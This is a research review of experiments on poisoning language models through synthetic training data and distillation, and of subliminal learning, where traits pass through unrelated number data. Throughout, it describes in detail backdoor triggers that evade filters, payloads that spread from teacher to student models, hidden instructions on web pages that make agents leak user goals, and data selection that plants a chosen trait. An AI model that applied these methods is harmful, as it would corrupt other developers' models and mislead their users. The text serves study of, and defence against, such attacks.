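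## Experiments on poison carried by model-generated text

A poisoned model can harm people who don't use it if another developer trains a student model on its answers. The payload may then pass to the student model, whose developer never handled the original poison and has no particular reason to look for it.

### From queries to a student

To build a small, cheap assistant, a company can collect queries from public datasets, users or hired writers and have a larger "teacher" model answer them. A filter, often another model, removes the bad answers, and the small "student" model trains on the rest. In some pipelines the teacher also works from source documents. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between methods in which a model writes from scratch on instruction and methods in which it transforms existing text.

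| Part of the pipeline | What an attacker could change | Who might be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | The subjects and words that the teacher sees | Anyone who contributes to a public collection |
| Source documents | What the teacher reads while it writes | Anyone whose pages or tools the teacher uses |
| Teacher's weights | How the teacher answers | Whoever poisoned its training data or published it |
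| Filter | Which answers survive | An insider, or the supplier of the filtering model |

The infection rate is the share of synthetic examples that contain the payload. Let $q$ be the share of queries that touch the poison's subject or contain its trigger. Let $a$ be the chance that the teacher produces the payload on such a query, and $b$ the chance that it does so on any other. Then

$$\text{infection rate}=qa+(1-q)b.$$

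Ordinary poison makes $a$ large but keeps $b$ close to zero so that the teacher looks normal. The infection rate therefore can't be much higher than $q$, and an attacker who only poisons the teacher doesn't control the queries.

### Why ordinary poison rarely spreads

In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, a paper from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how small $q$ is. They counted how many of the 4.3 million queries in three public datasets were related to the subjects of typical attacks, such as a particular politician.

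| Query dataset | Queries | Share on the poison's subject | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (general instructions) | 939,343 | 0.09% | About 845 |
| Tulu 3, another subject | 939,343 | 0.24% | About 2,250 |
| HH-RLHF (safety) | 160,800 | 0.23% | About 370 |
| OpenO1 (reasoning) | 3,201,061 | 0.00% | At most about 160 |

In the first row, the teacher has about 845 chances to produce the payload. Even if it produced it every time, only 0.09% of the dataset would be infected. Poisoning the teacher more heavily wouldn't raise this limit, because that doesn't change the queries.

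To test whether poison spreads through model-generated text, Liang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 models with 8 billion weights on 4,000 or 5,000 examples, 2% of them poisoned. The models then generated synthetic data by answering new queries from the same datasets. In 13 of 15 backdoor tests, the poisoned model produced the payload more than 80% of the time when a query contained the trigger. But the poisoned share of the synthetic data never exceeded 0.45%. For payloads without a trigger, the highest share was 1.1%.

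Liang and colleagues conclude that training on synthetic data is strongly resistant to existing attacks. This is convincing for a trigger like "blimrod", which no ordinary query contains, so the teacher never produces the payload. It is less convincing for a payload tied to a real subject, because 845 examples may be enough. Souly's team needed only 50 to 90 poisoned examples to backdoor GPT-3.5 Turbo, however large the fine-tuning dataset was. A fully poisoned teacher would also give the payload in every answer on its subject, leaving no clean answers on that subject to compete with it. A small experiment would probably miss the danger, because 0.09% of 5,000 queries is only four or five examples.

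### Payloads in answers on unrelated subjects

Liang and colleagues then looked for a way to raise $b$. In their poisoned examples, they put the payload inside an otherwise normal answer about something else. The teacher learns to add the payload to answers on many subjects, so clean queries are enough to spread it.

The experiments used three payloads that had no trigger: an opinion of a politician, a false value for the mathematical constant $e$, and a recommendation of one company. The highest infection rates were 86%, 62% and 88%, respectively. Results depended heavily on the method of inserting the payload, and some versions spread no better than ordinary poison. When a language model blended the payload into the surrounding text, the rates were between 14% and 58%.

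They also combined the method with five existing kinds of backdoor. The table gives the lowest and highest results among the five.

| Payload of the backdoor | Infection rate, ordinary | Infection rate, spreading version | Attack success on teacher, ordinary | Attack success on teacher, spreading version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 0–0.12% | 22–67% | 85–90% | 86–93% |
| Negative answers | 0–0.45% | 53–66% | 25–100% | 19–64% |
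| Refusals | 0–0.40% | 26–64% | 54–100% | 28–58% |

For the last two payloads, spreading usually weakened the backdoor in the teacher. A mixture of half ordinary and half spreading examples largely avoided this: attack success was between 70% and 100%, and infection rates were between 25% and 79%. But the teacher passes on only the spreading half, so Liang and colleagues warn that the mixture doesn't guarantee strong backdoors in students.

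An infection rate also overstates the damage, because it includes every answer that contains the payload, regardless of the rest of the answer. Some of the teachers' answers contained the false value of $e$ followed by a note that it was really the value of $\pi$. For the backdoors, the inserted text described the trigger and the response, and a student trained on that description might not learn to act on it.

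High infection rates should also be easy to notice. If 60% of answers contain an out-of-place sentence, someone who reads five answers at random has a $1-0.4^5\approx 99\%$ chance of seeing at least one such sentence. A program that counts repeated sentences would probably find them. Liang and colleagues describe no filter between teacher and student, so their rates are for unfiltered output.

The researchers tested a detector on the poisoned examples meant for the teacher. It averages how surprising the text is over a few neighbouring tokens and flags sudden peaks. With a window of three tokens, it caught 87% of examples with the payload in a random place, but only 29% when the researchers had chosen the place and blended the payload in. It also wrongly flagged 13.6% of clean examples. With a window of seven tokens, it flagged only 4.8% of clean examples, but caught just 41% of the random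 insertions and 10% to 12% of the blended ones.

The detector would do even worse with a realistic share of poisoned data. In the test, half the examples were poisoned. The detector caught 29% of the poisoned examples, and 68% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. In a dataset of 5,000 with 100 poisoned, the same detector would flag about 29 poisoned examples and 666 clean ones, so only 4% of the flagged examples would be poisoned.

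The infection rates were all measured on synthetic data, and the success rates in the table were measured on teacher models. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* says in its abstract that attacks succeed about as often on student models as on poisoned teachers, but the evidence is one short experiment in an appendix. Liang and colleagues trained five generations of models, each on text from the one before. Ordinary attacks weakened sharply after the first generation, while the spreading version stayed about as effective or became more so. They published these results as a graph without exact figures.

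### Poison that matches the student's queries

Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) measured student models in more detail in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*. They considered a contractor who slips examples into a teacher model's fine-tuning data. Their main payload was an advertisement for an invented company. The teacher, a Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights, trained on 10,000 examples. It then answered 500 queries for each of ten tasks, and the student, a smaller Gemma 2 model, trained on the answers.

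| Poison in the teacher's data | Tested on | Teacher's answers with the advertisement | Student's answers with the advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 examples of one task | That task | 69.4% | 76.9% |
| 25 examples of one task | Other tasks | 0% | 0% |
| 50 examples of various tasks | The student's ten tasks | 69.2% | 73.6% |
| 50 examples of various tasks | Tasks new to both models | 5.6% | 33.4% |

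This is consistent with the query argument, because $q$ was large here. The attacker could draw examples from the same kinds of query that the student's developer would use. The first attack covered one task out of ten, so $q$ was 10%, and in the other $q$ was 100%. If the teacher produced advertisements as often on the training queries as it did in tests, the infection rates were about 7% and 69%. The student's training data would then have contained roughly 350 or 3,500 advertisements, although the attacker wrote only 25 or 50.

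Chaudhari and colleagues say that the student amplifies the bias. On the target task, the rise from 69.4% to 76.9% is within the variation between their three runs. The rise from 5.6% to 33.4% on new tasks is much clearer. The student probably learned to advertise in general because most of its training examples, across ten different tasks, contained an advertisement.

They found similar effects with five other payloads, including phishing links and insecure code. Perplexity filters, bias detectors and language-model judges didn't reliably catch the poisoned examples. The attacker needs to know roughly what the student's developer will ask, but many developers use the same few public query datasets, so a good guess may be enough.

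### Backdoors that pass through distillation

Training a student to imitate a teacher is called distillation. So far the student has learned only from the teacher's text. A developer with fuller access to the teacher can also train the student to match its probabilities for every possible next token, by lowering

$$\sum_{v} p_{T}(v)\,\log\frac{p_{T}(v)}{p_{S}(v)},$$

where $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that teacher and student give to token $v$. This is often called logit distillation, after the raw scores behind the probabilities. It can reveal things that the text doesn't. If part of a trigger raises the teacher's chance of replying in French from 0.01% to 1%, almost every written answer will still be in English, but the student can learn from the hundredfold difference.

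Even so, ordinary backdoors mostly fail to pass from teacher to student. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) tested six backdoored teachers that answered harmful requests between 10% and 93% of the time when the trigger was present. After logit distillation on a common public dataset, all six students did so less than 6% of the time. The triggers hardly ever appeared in the queries, so again the teacher's backdoor was almost never activated.

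De Muri and colleagues then made a trigger out of several ordinary words that are each common in the distillation data but rarely all appear together. A single trigger word doesn't set off the teacher's backdoor, so the teacher's written answers look normal, but the word does slightly shift the teacher's output probabilities. Over many queries, the student learns the connection. The effect weakened when the researchers removed queries containing any of the words, which supports this explanation.

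When the payload was a switch to French, students in three pairs of models answered in French 50% to 69% of the time with the trigger and 2% to 3% without it. The results for harmful requests were less clear. A Qwen student complied with 63% of them when the trigger was present and 45% when it was absent, while a Mistral student complied with about 21% either way. In these cases, distillation had damaged the student's safety training in general. The harmful behavior transferred most clearly from one Llama 2 model to another, where the student complied with 25% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and 5% when it was absent.

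The attacker in these tests controlled the teacher's training. De Muri and colleagues leave open whether poisoning a small part of the teacher's data would be enough. In a direct comparison, *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that backdoors causing refusals passed only weakly through the teacher's text but substantially more through its probabilities. Knowledge of test questions passed through every route tried, even lists of numbers. An infection rate can't measure that kind of transfer because the data has no visible payload.

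### Hostile source documents

An attacker who can't change the teacher may still be able to mislead it while it works. *Malice in Agentland* is the most complete test of this because it follows the poison all the way to a student. In the web version, a Llama 3.1 agent with 70 billion parameters explored websites, some of which contained hidden instructions to leak the user's goal. Other copies of the same model worked out what each session had achieved and removed sessions that made little sense. Despite these two checks, 1,242 of the 54,000 examples in the final dataset (2.3%) were poisoned.

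After training on them, a smaller Llama model leaked data in 92% of tasks when it met the same hidden instructions, up from 41% before fine-tuning. In a second test, where the instructions came from a software tool, a Qwen model's rate rose from 17% to 100%. Because the Llama model already leaked data in 41% of tasks, much of the web result is ordinary prompt injection, as *Malice in Agentland* acknowledges. The student became far more likely to obey one particular text, which is a weaker result than a backdoor with a short, innocent-looking trigger. The baseline models also had no fine-tuning at all, so some of the rise may come from agent training in general.

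Screening the data with a separate model would have helped, but not enough. The best of four screening models caught 69% of the poisoned web examples without a false alarm, which would leave about 380. That is more than the 225 at which the attack began to have some effect when the researchers poisoned web data directly. On the tool data, the most sensitive screening model caught 21% of the poison while flagging half of the clean examples.

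Developers also have models rewrite ordinary web pages into cleaner prose for pretraining. A false claim in the source page can poison the result even if the rewriting model works as intended, because a faithful paraphrase repeats the claim. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) inserted each of four kinds of poison into about 250 to 300 web documents and had GPT-4o mini rewrite the documents paragraph by paragraph.

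| Inserted poison | What they looked for after rewriting | Share of documents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that one company or product is better than another | The claim | 65.3% |
| Harmful answer behind a trigger | The harmful content | 70.0% |
| Harmful answer behind a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Gibberish behind a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the prompt behind a trigger | The repeated text | 1.0% |

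Rewriting therefore works quite well against odd-looking triggers and poorly against fluent claims. At a survival rate of 6.7%, an attacker would need to start with about 3,700 documents for 250 to still contain the trigger after rewriting, compared with about 380 for the claims. Graf and colleagues measured only the rewritten text and did not train a student model on it. Their documents also contained no instructions to the rewriting model, and such instructions might have changed what it kept.

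### Outputs corrupted to deter copying

The owner of a teacher model sometimes has a reason to spoil the data it generates. Companies that sell access to a model don't want competitors to copy it by training on its answers, and the step-by-step reasoning that some models show is especially useful for copying. Several groups have proposed altering this reasoning so that it still looks helpful to a reader but makes poor training data. In poisoning terms, this is an untargeted attack whose payload is the copied model's failure.

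*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) does this while the teacher is writing. As *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) describes it, the method adds a penalty to the teacher's score for each possible next token:

$$p(v)\propto e^{\,z_v+\lambda d_v}.$$

Here $z_v$ is the teacher's normal score for token $v$. The term $d_v$ comes from a stand-in student and favours tokens that would be less useful for training. The strength of this term is set by $\lambda$. A small $\lambda$ barely harms a copier, while a large one makes the answers worse for everybody. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters* found that the method could make a model switch languages in the middle of an English question. The model could also give correct final answers with degraded reasoning, so testing accuracy alone would miss the harm to honest users.

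Later methods try to reduce that drawback. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) has a model rewrite the reasoning after it is generated, and reports cutting students' accuracy by up to 61.3%. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) changes only the sentences that matter most to the rest of the reasoning. The text remained coherent, but students trained on it also performed worse. Because these experiments trained students, they are good evidence that plausible-looking text can spoil training. They also show a weakness in a common filter that keeps reasoning if its final answer is correct.

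There is some evidence that Anthropic has built a defence of this kind. In March 2026 it accidentally published the source code of its programming tool Claude Code (Axios, *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026). The blogger alex000kim (2026) found an option in the code that tells the server to add definitions of fake tools to the model's instructions. Anyone recording the traffic to train a competing model would collect the fake definitions along with the real ones. The security company Trend Micro describes the same feature. Anthropic could turn the option on or off remotely. Neither alex000kim nor Trend Micro measured whether the fake definitions harmed a copied model.

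### Comparison with laboratory pipelines

The experiments reproduce the basic steps, but most leave out protections that a large developer would probably have. Liang's infection rates were measured with a single teacher and no filter. OpenAI names three of its own models as teachers for GPT-6 Astra, along with others it doesn't name. If one poisoned teacher wrote a fifth of a dataset and half of that teacher's answers were infected, the overall infection rate would be 10% before any filtering. *Malice in Agentland* comes closer to a real pipeline because it includes automatic checks, although the same model did the exploring and the checking.

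A laboratory has access to the probabilities of its own teacher models, and so does anyone who downloads an open-weight teacher. Companies that sell access to their models have a reason to hide these probabilities, as *Antidistillation Sampling* points out. De Muri's attack is therefore most relevant to developers who distil open models from an untrusted publisher. Inside a laboratory, the attack would require an insider or a way to plant the same backdoor in the teacher through its training data.

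The student models in these experiments learned from synthetic data only during fine-tuning, but some developers use it much earlier. According to *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Microsoft's Phi-3 models trained on a mixture of filtered web text and synthetic text throughout pretraining. The experiments don't show how much of a payload picked up that early would survive the long training that follows.

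The biggest gap in these experiments is that none tested an attacker who plants queries as well as poison. Liang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't influence the queries, which keeps $q$ low. But the survey also describes a method in which one model writes the queries, answers them and grades the answers. If that model were poisoned, it could raise $q$ itself and approve its own payloads. Outsiders may have some influence too, since about 302,000 of Olmo 3's fine-tuning examples came from public conversations with a chatbot. If an attacker got 1,000 conversations about one subject into such a collection, a poisoned teacher that later answered those queries would have 1,000 extra chances to produce the payload, more than the 845 in Liang's example.

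## Experiments on traits passed through unrelated generated data

In most synthetic-data experiments so far, someone who read enough of the teacher's text could have found the payload. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues reported a case where reading would not have helped. They instructed a language model to love a certain animal, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned another copy of the same model on those lists. The second copy then named that animal as its favourite more often. They called this subliminal learning: a student acquires a teacher's trait from data that never mentions the trait. *Nature* published the final version in 2026.

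### The number experiment

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure that most later experiments copy. The researchers give the teacher model a system prompt (a standing instruction that a model reads before the user's question) saying that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They ask it to continue short sequences of three-digit numbers, and a program discards any answer that contains anything other than correctly formatted numbers. The student starts as a copy of the same model and trains on about 10,000 of the remaining answers, without the system prompt. It then answers 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal.

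The effect appeared reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, Cloud and colleagues found it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step reasoning, and when the researchers fine-tuned the preference into the teacher instead of giving it in a prompt.

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) describes the main controls. Some students trained on numbers from a copy of the model with no added preference, which rules out the possibility that training on any numbers changes a model's favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues also shuffled the teacher's numbers across all its answers, so the same numbers appeared in a different order and after different prompts. In GPT-4.1 nano this sharply reduced the effect, so the preference can't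 have come mainly from how often each number occurred.

The size of the effect varies a lot. When Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with Qwen, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%, but a preference for dolphins didn't transfer at all. Cloud and colleagues found that transfer failed when the teacher and the student started from different models.

### The theorem on shared starting weights

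Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this failure. As *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, if teacher and student start from the same weights, one step of training on any of the teacher's outputs can't move the student away from the teacher.

A model with only two weights, $w=(w_1,w_2)$, shows why. Suppose the score $a\cdot w$, with $a=(2,1)$, measures its preference for owls, and the score $c\cdot w$, with $c=(1,-3)$, measures its tendency to write a certain number. Training the teacher to prefer owls moves its weights by a small step $\varepsilon a$, which changes its number score by $\varepsilon\,(c\cdot a)=\varepsilon(2-3)=-\varepsilon$. The student starts from the same original weights and trains only to match the teacher's new number score. Gradient descent lowers the student's number score by moving its weights in the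 direction $-c=(-1,3)$. This changes its owl score in proportion to $a\cdot(-1,3)=-2+3=1$, so its preference for owls increases without any training on owls. For any $a$ and $c$, the change in the owl score is proportional to $(c\cdot a)^2$, so it is never negative.

The same argument works for a neural network. Let $\theta_0$ be the shared starting weights and $\theta_0+\varepsilon\Delta$ the teacher's weights after a small training step. For an input $x$, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the network's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs have then changed by about $\varepsilon J\Delta$. If the student lowers the squared gap between its outputs and the teacher's, with learning rate $\eta$, its first step is

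$$\delta=\eta J^{\top}(\varepsilon J\Delta)=\eta\varepsilon\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta,$$

and the overlap between the student's step and the teacher's is

$$\Delta\cdot\delta=\eta\varepsilon\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^{2}\ \ge\ 0.$$

This holds for any $x$, including a request for random numbers. The overlap is zero only if the teacher's training left its outputs on $x$ unchanged. Since $\Delta$ is also the direction that improves the teacher's score on its own task, a small enough step can't make the student worse at that task either.

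The proof assumes identical starting weights, a very small change in the teacher and a single small step by the student. Real fine-tuning takes hundreds of steps, although Brockers and colleagues cite later work in which the overlap stayed positive throughout training. The proof also assumes that the student sees the teacher's complete outputs. Training on sampled numbers gives the same step only on average, and filtering changes which samples are left. The best-known version of the experiment uses a system prompt, which doesn't alter the teacher's weights, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover it. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the effect will be, so even a tiny rise would satisfy it.

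If the models start from different weights, the gap between their outputs includes every other difference between them, and the student's $J$ differs from the teacher's. The square disappears from the formula, so the student may move in either direction. The theorem therefore neither guarantees nor rules out transfer between different models.

Brockers and colleagues tested how much of the teacher's and student's starting weights must match, using a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network had an output for each of the ten digits and some extra outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits, and the student trained only to match the teacher's extra outputs on random noise. The student learned to recognise digits despite never seeing any in training. This still worked when the researchers randomised the student's hidden layers or gave it a different architecture,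 provided that both networks started with the same output layers and had enough extra outputs. When they randomised the layer that names the digit, accuracy stayed at chance. The result may not carry over directly to language models, which use the same output layer for numbers and animals.

### Entangled and divergent tokens

According to two rival accounts, the signal is in the numbers themselves. Zur and colleagues argued that some tokens are entangled, so that making a model more likely to write "owl" also makes it more likely to write "087". Training a model on many 087s would then make it more likely to write "owl". Tokens may be entangled because a model has far fewer internal dimensions than tokens, so it can't adjust every token's probability independently.

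Schrodi and colleagues found that transfer continued after they removed the entangled tokens. They traced it instead to divergence tokens, the tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written different numbers. These make up about 5% of the tokens, and excluding them from training removed most of the effect. This locates the signal but doesn't explain how a few unusual digits change a model's favourite animal. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also point out that a student trained by a teacher that prefers cats never names cats as its least favourite animal, which a simple link between a number and the word "cat" would not explain.

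Tang and colleagues found that how often each number appears can matter more than the shuffling test suggested. They counted how often a biased teacher began its answers with each number, then drew new numbers at random in those proportions. The new sequences had no meaningful order and no connection with the prompts. They still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in versions of Pythia with 160 million weights, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models with a billion weights. Which feature of the numbers matters seems to depend on the model.

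### A direction in the model's activations

Blank and colleagues explain the transfer by what happens inside the model. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Adding a fixed list, known as a steering vector, can push the model towards a trait. They calculated the vector for "loves cats" as

$$v_{\text{teacher}}=\text{average activation with the cat prompt}-\text{average activation with a neutral prompt}.$$

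They propose that the system prompt affects the teacher much as this vector would, and that the student learns a similar vector because doing so is an efficient way to imitate the teacher's numbers. The vector affects both the numbers a model writes and its opinions about cats, so a student that learns it from the numbers also acquires the opinions.

Their best evidence comes from interventions. Removing the vector from the teacher while it generated the numbers, with the cat prompt still in place, eliminated nearly all the transfer. Adding the vector to a model without the prompt produced numbers that transmitted the preference. In the trained student, undoing the change along the learned direction removed more than half of the effect. They acknowledge that the account is incomplete, because adding the student's vector to the original model didn't fully reproduce the student's preference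 for cats.

The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, a preference usually passed to students if the animal's vector could steer the original Qwen model (a correlation of 0.75), and it never passed for the four animals where steering had no effect. Tang and colleagues found a similar correlation among 102 fine-tuned teachers, but it disappeared once they controlled for how strongly each teacher preferred the animal, which is easier to measure. This weakens the case that steering has predictive value of its own, but it doesn't affect the evidence from the interventions.

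Steering predicted trait transfer better than entangled tokens did when both were compared on the same data. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, measured transfer among 30 traits in each of 12 settings on Qwen2.5. The correlation between how strongly the teacher's vector promoted a trait and the actual transfer ranged from 0.35 to 0.81, compared with −0.13 to 0.44 for two measures based on entangled tokens.

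### Adapters and matching prompts

Most of these students learned through low-rank adapters (LoRA), the kind of added weights that Bowen and colleagues trained. An adapter adds the product of two thin matrices to an original weight matrix $W_0$:

$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the weight change can have, and $\alpha$ sets its overall strength. In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA. With Qwen, the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks, weaker at lower and higher ranks, and absent when they trained all the weights.

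They also found that the trait usually passed to the student only when the system prompt was the same in training and in the test. The table gives the share of answers that named a wolf after training with Qwen's default prompt. The untrained model named a wolf in 8.9% of its answers.

| Adapter rank | Tested with the same prompt | Tested with no system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% |
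| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% |

When the system prompt said that the model was ChatGPT in both training and testing, the student named a wolf in 97.9% of its answers. When the same student was tested with the Qwen prompt, the share fell to 0.9%. In students trained with the Qwen prompt, switching the adapter on only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect. The system prompt had, in effect, become an accidental trigger, so a company that wrote its own system prompt or an auditor who tested without one might never see the trait.

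Feng (2026) replied in *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* that the pattern across ranks comes from using one learning rate for all of them. With the rate from Nief's experiments, Feng got the same rise and fall. When Feng tuned the rate separately for each rank, low ranks transferred the preference from 10,000 examples, while high ranks and full fine-tuning needed more. At 250,000 examples, every adapter rank transferred the preference, and full fine-tuning approached the same level as the data grew to a million examples. Adding new examples helped more than repeating old ones, with two passes over 25,800 examples having a larger effect than 40 passes over 10,000. Feng excluded models that had stopped writing coherently, so general damage to the models doesn't explain the results.

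In October 2026 Tang and colleagues also got transfer under full fine-tuning, with only 10,000 sequences and a much smaller model. The preference transferred with plain gradient descent but not with AdamW, the usual optimiser, at any of eight learning rates. This contradicts Blank and colleagues' finding that transfer in language models needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight. Plain gradient descent needed a learning rate several hundred times higher, which may be why others had missed the effect. But the students that acquired the preference also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Their loss rose by about 1 to 4 units, which multiplies perplexity by 3 to 55, so few developers would release such a model.

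Together these results refute the claim that subliminal learning needs adapters. Much of the fragility that Nief's team described remains, because the effect still depends on the learning rate, the optimiser and the amount of varied data. The replies provide less evidence about whether prompts need to match. Tang's models had no system prompt or chat format, and the number prompts shared little wording with the test questions, so matching can't be necessary in every model. Feng varied the rank, learning rate and data, but didn't repeat the prompt tests on Qwen. An effect confined to adapters would still matter to the many people who fine-tune open models with them.

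### Transfer between different models

The theorem and the steering account both suggest that numbers generated by one model should be poor at passing a trait to a different model. Blank and colleagues found that steering OLMo towards a trait made it worse at predicting numbers from a Qwen teacher with the same trait. The two models apparently represent the trait in ways that affect their numbers differently.

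Tang and colleagues tested this more systematically, using families of small models that differ in one respect at a time, such as their random starting weights or the order of their pretraining data. Three published Pythia models that supposedly had different starting weights turned out to share them, so the researchers trained replacements. They counted a run as a success only if the student was more likely to name the animal than every control student was.

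| How student and teacher differ | Runs that beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) | Largest rise (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Order of pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Starting weights | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Size (160 or 410 million weights) | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
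| Architecture (Pythia or OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Transfer between different models is real but weak. When the models differed in starting weights and data order, 5,010 runs beat every control, and chance would rarely have produced more than 586. However, 81% of these runs didn't beat the controls, and the successful ones had a median rise of less than one point. The medians make transfer look stronger than it was because they leave out the runs that failed. The strongest results often came after long training that had also damaged the student.

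Only the first row meets the theorem's condition, because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights. Two models with the same random initial weights have different weights after pretraining if the data order differs. Changing only that order reduced the median from 35.3 points to 6.0. The gap was narrower among OLMo models, where the median was 9.6 points for the same model and 2.5 for one with a different initialisation and pretraining dataset.

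Models passed on preferences much more easily when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities. The student wrote ordinary prose that didn't mention animals, and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next token. The preference transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. But words related to the teacher's animal were among its ten most likely tokens more than a hundred times as often as they were for the original model, even though those words never appeared in the text. When the researchers removed animal names from the probabilities, transfer dropped sharply, and it almost disappeared from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one.

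### Log-linearity and selected data

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, offer a more general account, which doesn't require the teacher to write anything. They start from the observation that a language model's log-probabilities have a fairly simple structure. For a system prompt $s$, a user's prompt $p$ and a response $r$,

$$\log \Pr(r\mid s,p)\approx\langle\phi(s),\psi(p,r)\rangle,$$

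where $\phi$ and $\psi$ turn text into vectors with about 10,000 dimensions and the angle brackets mean their inner product. This is what they mean by log-linearity. The effect of adding the prompt "You really love owls" is then a direction, $\phi(s)-\phi(\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt.

Syla and Li (2026) work through the consequences in lecture notes of the same name. Fine-tuning on examples $(p_i,r_i)$ pulls the model towards the sum of their vectors $\psi(p_i,r_i)$. The overlap between that sum and the owl direction is about

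$$\sum_i\big[\log\Pr(r_i\mid s,p_i)-\log\Pr(r_i\mid p_i)\big].$$

Each term measures how much more likely the response is with the owl prompt than without it. If a teacher with the owl prompt wrote the responses, the average term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, so it can't be negative. Individual terms may be tiny, but 10,000 of them can add up, as the 90 harmless facts about Hitler did. After fine-tuning, the student behaves somewhat as if it had the owl prompt.

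The same formula lets an attacker pick examples from an existing dataset. For a preference pair with a better answer $r^+$ and a worse answer $r^-$, the score is

$$\big[\log\Pr(r^+\mid s,p)-\log\Pr(r^-\mid s,p)\big]-\big[\log\Pr(r^+\mid p)-\log\Pr(r^-\mid p)\big].$$

Aden-Ali and colleagues kept the pairs with the highest scores and trained a student on them. The student learned to answer in Spanish from pairs that contained no Spanish. The method also worked for favourite animals and an "evil ruler" persona, and it transferred between model families. Feng reproduced the owl version with the top 5% of a large preference collection. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) found that training on the selected pairs strengthened the trait more than training on a random subset of the same collection.

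This may be the most important result in the area for poisoning. Every example is genuine, and the attacker only decides which ones to leave out. Fendley and colleagues had identified deletion attacks as a gap in the research, and this one produces a behaviour the attacker chose. However, the attacker must control the selection and remove most of the collection.

The theory explains the failures less well. It assumes that $\psi$ is roughly the same for every model. If that were equally true of all text, numbers generated by one model should pass traits to another about as well as selected preference pairs do, but they don't. $\psi$ may be more similar across models for ordinary language than for random digits, which would also fit the steering account.

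### Related traits and images

Most experiments test only the trait the researchers gave the teacher. Zhao and Zhong measured all 30 traits in a category after each run, and found in October 2026 that students often shifted towards a trait related to the intended one. For instance, a teacher that liked emerald could raise the student's probability of "green" more than that of "emerald". In 678 of 900 evaluations (75%), some other trait gained more than the teacher's own, and in 508 a trait from the same group did. They measured gains relative to the original model, which can make a small absolute change look large, but the pattern persisted when they compared final probabilities. All the teachers and students started from the same model.

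Zhao and Zhong also found structured transfer in Llama 3.1, where Nief and colleagues had found none. The results may differ because Zhao and Zhong looked at probabilities, while Nief's team counted sampled answers. In one of Feng's runs, the probability of "cat" rose steadily while the share of sampled answers naming a cat stayed near zero for a thousand training steps. Counting answers can therefore miss a trait that a model has begun to acquire.

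Subliminal learning can transmit more than likes and dislikes. *Subliminal Transfer of Positional Biases in Language Models* reports that a preference for a particular letter in multiple-choice questions passed to students in seven of eight models. The shifts ranged from less than 0.2 percentage points to about 10.

In November 2026 Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, tested whether training on numbers could affect generated pictures. Their student, Qwen3-VL-8B, processes both text and images, and the image generator Qwen-Image uses the same model to interpret prompts. They trained each student on 100,000 number sequences and then put it into the generator. A cat student raised the share of pictures showing a cat by 8.9 percentage points for the prompt "My favorite cute creature." An owl student raised the share showing an owl by 7.9 points for "A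 creature of the night." For colours and art styles, the change was less than one point, although the students' internal representations of images had shifted towards them. The generator seems to take a colour from one key word, such as "dress", and the general shift at that word was too small to change the colour.

Students often learned the topic of their teacher's prompt but not the attitude it expressed. Students of teachers prompted to hate cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. Attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it. An attacker who wanted a model to disparage a company could end up promoting it. Amjith and colleagues could also identify nearly every student's trait,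 including traits that never showed up in the pictures, by translating the changes in the student's weights into words.

### Attack or accident

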